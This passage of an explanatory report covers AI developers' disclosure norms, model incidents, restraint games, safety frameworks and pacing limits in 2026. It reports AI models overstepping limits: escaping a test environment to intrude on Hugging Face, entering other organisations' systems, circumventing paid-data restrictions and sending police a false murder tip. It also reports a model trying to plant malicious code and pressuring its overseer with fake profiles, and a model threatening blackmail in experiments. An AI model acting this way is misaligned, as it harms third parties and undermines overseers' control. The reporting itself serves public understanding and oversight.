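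Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Claude found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal.

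Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, about a weakness in it in June. On 28 July it published a paper with demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) publicised the weakness even though university staff had helped design the scheme. Some software vendors have threatened to sue people who reported similar weaknesses to them.

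No law required Anthropic to warn the designers, and by waiting a month or two to publish, it risked someone else publishing first. Compliance was otherwise easy because nobody was using HAWK, NIST holds such contests so that people will attack the candidates, and the discovery was good publicity for Anthropic's model. The company acknowledged that harder cases would come. In the same post, it asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that attackers could exploit immediately, and suggested that academia, government and industry would have to work out the answer together.

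### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On Wednesday 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to newer standards faster. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that Saturday that they had made the discoveries.

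The table compares both cases with coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

| Step | Ordinary software flaw | HAWK | The December findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | To the vendor | To the designers, with advance copies to US government and industry partners | To the US government |
| Date for publishing details | Fixed in advance | Publication within two months | None announced |
| Repair | A patch | Withdrawing an unused scheme | Replacing cryptography across the internet |
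| Outside check before the announcement | By the vendor | By academics | By government agencies |
| What the public learns | Full details | The method and working code | That weaknesses exist, and that newer standards don't share them |

Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first step of the security researchers' norm but set no fixed deadline. A 90-day deadline would have exposed people who could not have replaced their cryptography in time. No single vendor could repair a weakness in the underlying mathematics, and even the two companies expected to need until the first half of 2027 to replace the cryptography in their own systems. Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

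Anthropic and OpenAI described their report to the government as prompt but withheld when they made the discoveries. Without a date or the name of an algorithm, outsiders cannot hold the companies to anything. Project Zero's norm works partly because the team publishes the date of each report, so anyone can count the days since it was made.

Others may also discover a weakness before it is repaired, even if the companies keep it secret. The two companies made their discoveries separately, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They did not say in their statement whether they found the same weakness, but if they did, it has already been rediscovered once.

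The official advice may also have revealed something about the secret. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that it doesn't approve for government use, but it didn't call any of them broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the secret might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic. He may be wrong, but defenders need to know what to replace, and attackers can read the same instructions, much as they can study a software patch to find the flaw it fixes.

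### Who can check a secret finding?

Government officials can check the claim if the companies show them the work. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. His confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the finding, but readers still have to take its seriousness on trust.

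Some independent experts may know more, but Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understood that any who did were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Chefs use a similar sanction when they stop answering a colleague's questions. In this case, the sanction protects secrecy and silences the people best placed to correct the companies or the government.

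Other people guessed. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main types of web encryption were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, recounts fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm the alarm, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

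Anthropic had handled another finding differently that autumn. On 16 November it gave outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new quantum-resistant standards. Some of these cryptographers belonged to the group that became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members advise on how to disclose such discoveries. Anthropic published its results on 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day.

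The group concluded that the new attack mattered in theory but would take vastly more computation against the current standards than known attacks, which are already far from practical. Readers therefore got an independent estimate of the danger along with the news. This case was easier than the one in December because an impractical attack is safe to publish and any cryptographer could check the group's reasoning.

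A similar panel could examine secret findings under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its judgement of how serious they are. The public would still have to trust the panel, but not the finder or an intelligence agency. The panel would also need time to check the findings. The attack on HAWK could be tested by running it, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in another of Mythos's results, an attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher.

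Cryptography also offers ways to prove a claim while hiding the method. Someone who can forge signatures can prove it by signing a message that a sceptic has chosen, though this would reveal which algorithm is weak and works only if the attack is practical. A finder can also publish a digital fingerprint of a sealed report, which lets anyone confirm years later what the finder knew and when. People could then at least check whether the companies had been prompt.

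### When models cause harm

Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026, even though they have less to gain from such disclosures. An account of a model breaking into another company's computers is embarrassing, even if it also shows the model's skill.

| Date | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An intruder had entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI |
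| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a test | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| 26 August | A full technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI |
| 9 September | A fourth intrusion by a Claude model, dating from January | Anthropic |
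| 9 October | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic |

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet once Hugging Face was investigating. In its August report, the company went further and conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

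Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July is better evidence of a norm. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic published its findings within nine days of that announcement and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. No outside complaint seems to have prompted the search. But the White House was then drafting a voluntary framework for advanced models, so Anthropic also had political reasons to look responsible.

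The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, but missed a set that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Having to collect records for an outside review thus led Anthropic to uncover an incident before the review began.

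In the British institute's case, disclosure didn't depend on the developer's willingness. The institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed. In the most serious one, according to the office of an American congressman (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the model tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The institute published its account first, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

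The October report on websites covered less serious behaviour, such as getting around restrictions on paid data. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic called the impact minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

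One organisation identified itself. On 18 July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before publishing. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

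Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after its model sent it. If so, the company knew about it for at most 19 of the 81 days before the police heard. A norm of prompt disclosure can't shorten the time before discovery unless it also requires companies to monitor their models.

California had required developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026. The requirement covers grave events, and a false tip that the police website marked as spam falls well short of that threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer to it. The requirement did not call for a detailed public account of either incident.

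A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses which questions to answer. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, and asked again.

### Why silence is hard to punish

Economists argue that withholding test results should hurt a developer's reputation even when no law requires disclosure. If customers know that every developer has tested its models, they might first assume that one that publishes nothing got an average result. Developers with better results will then publish them. Customers will expect worse of those still silent, so the best of that group will publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

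The argument holds only if customers know that a result exists and care what it is. Customers can see when a new model has no system card, which may be why missing cards attract criticism, but they can't see when a company has made a dangerous discovery or when its model has misbehaved on a stranger's website. When most companies have nothing to report in a given month, customers can infer very little from a company's silence.

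Harsher punishment can't easily make up for this. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a 40% chance of detection was enough to deter the rancher. At 5%, his neighbours would have to make the sanction more than seven times heavier to deter him.

Critics can also end up punishing disclosure. Anthropic's reports drew hostile headlines and letters from Congress, which a company that never searched its records would have avoided. A commentator for O'Reilly praised Anthropic's openness about experiments in which Claude threatened to blackmail a user, and thought most other developers would rather keep such a result quiet. If reporters and politicians treat a company that reports an incident as worse than those that report nothing, they discourage other companies from looking for incidents.

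Crootof's pretext problem also arises here. Anthropic was sensible to withhold the names of the affected websites and the December methods, but a company hiding an embarrassing failure could offer the same justification.

Staying silent about a dangerous capability is riskier for developers when outsiders can find out about it themselves. Victims, government testers and rivals have all done so, and some developers now let assessors work inside the company.

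### Disclosure and the seven conditions

| Condition | How disclosure fares |
|---|---|
| Few members, who keep dealing with each other | Mostly met among the leading American developers, who test one another's models and issue joint statements |
| Visible breaches | Met for a missing system card, but not for a hidden finding or incident |
| Control of something members want | Partly met: critics can damage a reputation, but the developer usually controls the information |
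| Bystanders who punish | Partly met: rivals' staff criticised xAI, but critics also punish companies that disclose |
| A small gain from each breach | Met for routine cards, but not for a result that could delay a launch or frighten investors |
| Everyone able to do the act belongs | Not met, though one company's silence doesn't undo another's report |
| Agreement on the rule | Met on publishing a card, but not on its contents, its timing or which models need one |

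The sixth condition matters less for disclosure than for model weights. A norm of secrecy fails with the first leak, but if nine developers in ten report their incidents, the public learns most of what it needs to know, and other companies can fix similar faults in their own tests. The exception is a danger that only the silent company knows about.

The greater obstacle is that outsiders may be unable to tell when a developer withholds a dangerous finding. The custom of publishing system cards has survived several breaches because anyone can see whether a card exists. Developers have also reported findings and incidents that outsiders might never have discovered, but the evidence comes mainly from two companies in a year when Congress and the White House were paying close attention.

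## Will a developer hold back a dangerous model if its rivals may not?

A developer that discloses a dangerous capability still has to decide whether to sell the model. If a rival may soon sell something similar, a developer that holds back alone could lose customers without preventing any harm.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each trained a model with the same dangerous capability, and each must choose whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives hypothetical scores, with A's first.

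| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose that other people impose a sanction of 2 on a developer that releases alone.

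| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too. But if A expects B to release, A still does better by releasing. Mutual restraint and mutual release are both stable, because neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

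The game also shows how confident A has to be. Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will hold back, and let S be the sanction on a lone releaser. A expects 3p from holding back and (4 − S)p + (1 − p) from releasing, so it should hold back if

p > 1/S

With a sanction of 2, A prefers to hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a sanction of 4, that likelihood needs to exceed just 25%. If the sanction is 1 or less, A has no reason to prefer holding back, even if it is certain that B will.

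Restraint is harder with more rivals. If a single release removes the benefit of everyone else's restraint, p becomes the probability that all the others hold back. With four rivals deciding independently and a sanction of 2, each would have to be about 84% likely to hold back.

If every developer that released faced a sanction of 2, even when both released, A would do better to hold back whatever it expected its rival to do. But two companies that have both released are in a weak position to punish each other, so someone else would have to impose the sanction.

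Rivals that meet repeatedly can also threaten to end their restraint for good after a breach. In the first table, a lone releaser would gain 1 point once and then lose 2 points in every later round. By the earlier formula for repeated games, the threat works if δ, the weight a developer puts on the next round, is at least one-third. That threshold is low, but it assumes that the first release doesn't win a permanent lead, and the threat does nothing for the victims of that release.

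The scores are the weakest part of the argument. A developer that thinks its model might escape its control has a selfish reason to hold it back, so releasing alone may be worth much less than 4. The table is more realistic for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which mostly harm people other than the developer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It wanted defenders to use the model first. It also wanted better safeguards for detecting and blocking dangerous answers before it sold models this capable widely, and it planned to test those safeguards on a less dangerous model.

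Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. OpenAI was not among the named partners.

Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Credits cost a company only the computing behind them, so the pledge cost Anthropic less than its face value. Anthropic probably gave up more by not selling the model to everyone else, though outsiders can't calculate those lost sales.

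Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restriction a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Because Anthropic's business is selling access to its best models, this departure is better evidence of restraint than a closed developer's refusal to publish weights, which it would keep secret anyway.

Marketing could also explain the decision to withhold the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially. A long account of a model too dangerous to sell could be very effective advertising for the next one. But the danger was real, since outside security firms later confirmed most of the flaws they checked. An ordinary launch could also have brought Anthropic plenty of publicity, as well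 as revenue.

A shortage of computing capacity is harder to rule out as the reason Anthropic limited the number of users, though Anthropic did not cite one. A company with too few processors might well prefer fifty customers to millions, and might charge them a high price. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain critical software and gave them free use.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access to Mythos. Its launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to its models through their cloud services and were presumably pleased to get Mythos early. Limiting the number of users also gives competitors fewer chances to train their own models on Mythos's answers.

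Safety seems the best explanation for the form the restriction took, but Anthropic's lead made it commercially viable. The company reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of coding tasks, so customers who couldn't have it had no better model to switch to. In the two-developer game, a company that holds back alone gets nothing because its rival takes the market, but Anthropic didn't appear to face such a rival in April.

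Other developers' later behaviour was mixed. In July Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a weaker model with ineffective safeguards. In September OpenAI let only trusted testers use the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model. The US government had by then put limits on other new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with US officials when it announced its own restriction, but did not say that they had asked for it.

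Anthropic also loosened its restriction over time. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access that let qualifying security professionals use its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on their requests. The six months of restraint had given selected defenders a head start, which was the restriction's stated purpose.

### What safety frameworks promise about rivals

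Anthropic dropped a promise to pause dangerous AI development six weeks before it withheld Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of its safety framework committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

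*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic turned some of the more demanding future safeguards, such as much stronger protection against theft of model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. The July 2026 version of the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors.

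| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
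| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises are therefore not about skill at cyberattacks, and Anthropic went beyond them when it withheld Mythos Preview.

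The two promises also leave a gap when a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. The first doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, and an April revision made clear that it remains free to do so. But it has no duty to pause in this situation, where the pressure to release would be greatest.

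The gap may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before put its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards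 to the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

| Developer | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No duty to delay, but may choose to |
| OpenAI | May relax its safeguards, under published conditions, but must stay above the rival |
| Google DeepMind | May not adopt some of its own protocols |

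OpenAI's conditions are the most useful to outsiders because the required public announcement would let them object. But the conditions are less strict than they look. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk. It could also easily keep stronger safeguards than a rival that has none.

### Promises that depend on other promises

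In the first table, a company's promise to hold back whatever its rivals do is hard to believe, because keeping it could leave the company with nothing. A promise to hold back if others do is easier to keep, and it gives rivals a reason to hold back because they know they won't lose the market to a competitor by doing so. If two developers make this promise and each can see what the other is doing, they can settle on holding back and get 3 points each.

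When developers promise to hold back only if enough of their rivals do, one release can lead to others. Suppose one of five developers releases a dangerous model regardless of what the others do. The second will release once one rival has, the third once two have, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. All five end up releasing, although the other four would have held back if the first had. If the second developer had been willing to tolerate one release, only the first would have released.

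Bad information can start such a chain without any breach. Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor, and a rival that takes precautions but publishes little may look careless. Two developers could each release a model because neither could confirm that the other was holding back.

Critics think Anthropic itself started the breakdown of voluntary commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw the new policy as a broken commitment, and raises the question of why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. This is a serious problem, since a company that rewrites a promise before the feared situation arises makes all such promises less believable. But the old promise might have failed the first time it became hard to keep, and a rival that had relied on it would then have been worse off. The new policy describes more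 honestly what Anthropic will do, but gives rivals less assurance.

A company can also influence expectations by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top", in which responsible practices help a company attract staff and customers until competitors copy those practices. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that when a leading company sets an example, it encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety.

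In the most recent example, a broad one, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If rivals use the pause to win Anthropic's customers, they will confirm the fear behind its conditional policy.

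### A shared limit

Several proposals in late 2026 aimed to replace this guesswork with a common rule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested basing one on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

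loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Better models have lower perplexities. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI published a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models. These scores are losses, and correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the latest models.

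Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors see where the company stands. The disclosure was therefore the kind of small sacrifice that might persuade others to reciprocate.

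On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

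Developers have reported some restraint. After an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost". An escape threatens the developer as well as the public, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

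A limit on pretraining loss alone would miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Such a limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

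Companies' scores are also hard to compare. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) adds that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have an average loss of 1.2 per word, the one that uses 1.2 tokens per word will score 1.0 per token and the one that uses 1.5 will score 0.8. The second would look much closer to a limit even though both predict text equally well.

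An outside body could solve this problem fairly easily by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, so it would satisfy any perplexity limit. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but a company could find subtler ones, and people might disagree in good faith about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

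A norm based on perplexity would therefore need inspectors who could read a company's training data and code. Outsiders can see a release, but not a training run that crosses a limit inside a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures with access similar to that of its own risk staff. This would make breaches much easier to see, though only at companies that admit evaluators.

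Developers have not yet agreed on a rule for pacing AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies backed calls for pacing in July, but *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows what it would involve. Anthropic's October roadmap promised a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some limit should exist and that progress past it should depend on safety, but they have not agreed on a number. Rivals that agree to delay their products may also have to worry about competition law.

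A limit would also become more tempting to break the longer it lasted. Larsen and his colleagues point out that companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that then broke the rule could apply all those methods at once and become much more capable very quickly. The gain from a breach, G in the formula for repeated games, would therefore rise every month. Larsen and his colleagues still favour the proposal, because a temporary delay is useful and developers could improve a flawed standard later. But they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

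Altman and Brockman's proposal could make each developer more confident that the others will hold back. In the two-developer game, that confidence doesn't help if the sanction for releasing alone is too small, and the proposal includes no sanction.

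## Who can punish a company that breaks a norm?

An AI developer is a company that answers to investors and customers, and it can prosper while other developers despise it. Chefs and comedians are individuals who need their colleagues, so they are a poor guide to who could punish an AI developer. The American chemical and nuclear power industries are closer comparisons. Each set up a scheme to police its own safety after an accident frightened the public, but only the nuclear scheme was backed by serious penalties.

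### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry worsened during the 1980s, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

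Members had to keep reducing waste, but could choose by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

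King and Lenox used the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

King and Lenox found no sign that membership in the programme helped. After 1990, non-members' annual reductions in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The data are therefore better evidence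 that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. King and Lenox suggest that membership made poor performers look like everyone else to outsiders who couldn't measure the difference. A published safety framework could do the same for a careless AI developer.

From 2005 the association required independent audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. According to an earlier draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna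 and Delgado, 2013), the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. The standard did not set a level of emissions, so a company could pass without reducing its pollution.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December because they feared that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) comes from a chief executive who told his peers that each of them was a hostage of every other.

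The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Each year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and showed them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an account by Rees in which one of these executives called the method "management by embarrassment".

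| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities |
| Who checked | Each company checked itself | Teams of about 20, including staff from other utilities |
| How often | Every year | Every two years, with two weeks on site |
| What a bad result could cost | Embarrassment | Embarrassment, higher insurance premiums and trouble with the regulator |

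The insurer was a mutual company, so the utilities shared the cost of one another's accidents. It charged less to insure the plants with the best INPO grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to prove that its oversight was equally good, and the insurer's board would have discussed dropping the utility.

INPO could not close a plant, but it reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors repeatedly found safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job, and the company did too little to fix them. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. By then INPO had been complaining for at least three years, so embarrassment alone had not been enough to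 make the company fix the problems.

American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every utility belonged to it, so there were no non-members for comparison. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, changes at the NRC, and pricing rules that rewarded plants for running without interruption. Greenpeace criticises INPO for its secrecy and for failing to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002.

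AI developers would find INPO difficult to copy. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between the nuclear utilities. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers. Inspectors borrowed from one developer would also learn a rival's trade secrets, a problem the oil spill commission expected in offshore drilling. No regulator comparable to the NRC licenses AI models.

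### Employees

AI developers depend on employees whose skills are scarce and who know about test results that outsiders never see, which gives those employees power over the company. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week. The threat was effective, but the employees made it to bring Altman back, not to enforce a safety norm.

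The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July 2026 contained no threat. It said that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Willison later reported a total of 1,324.

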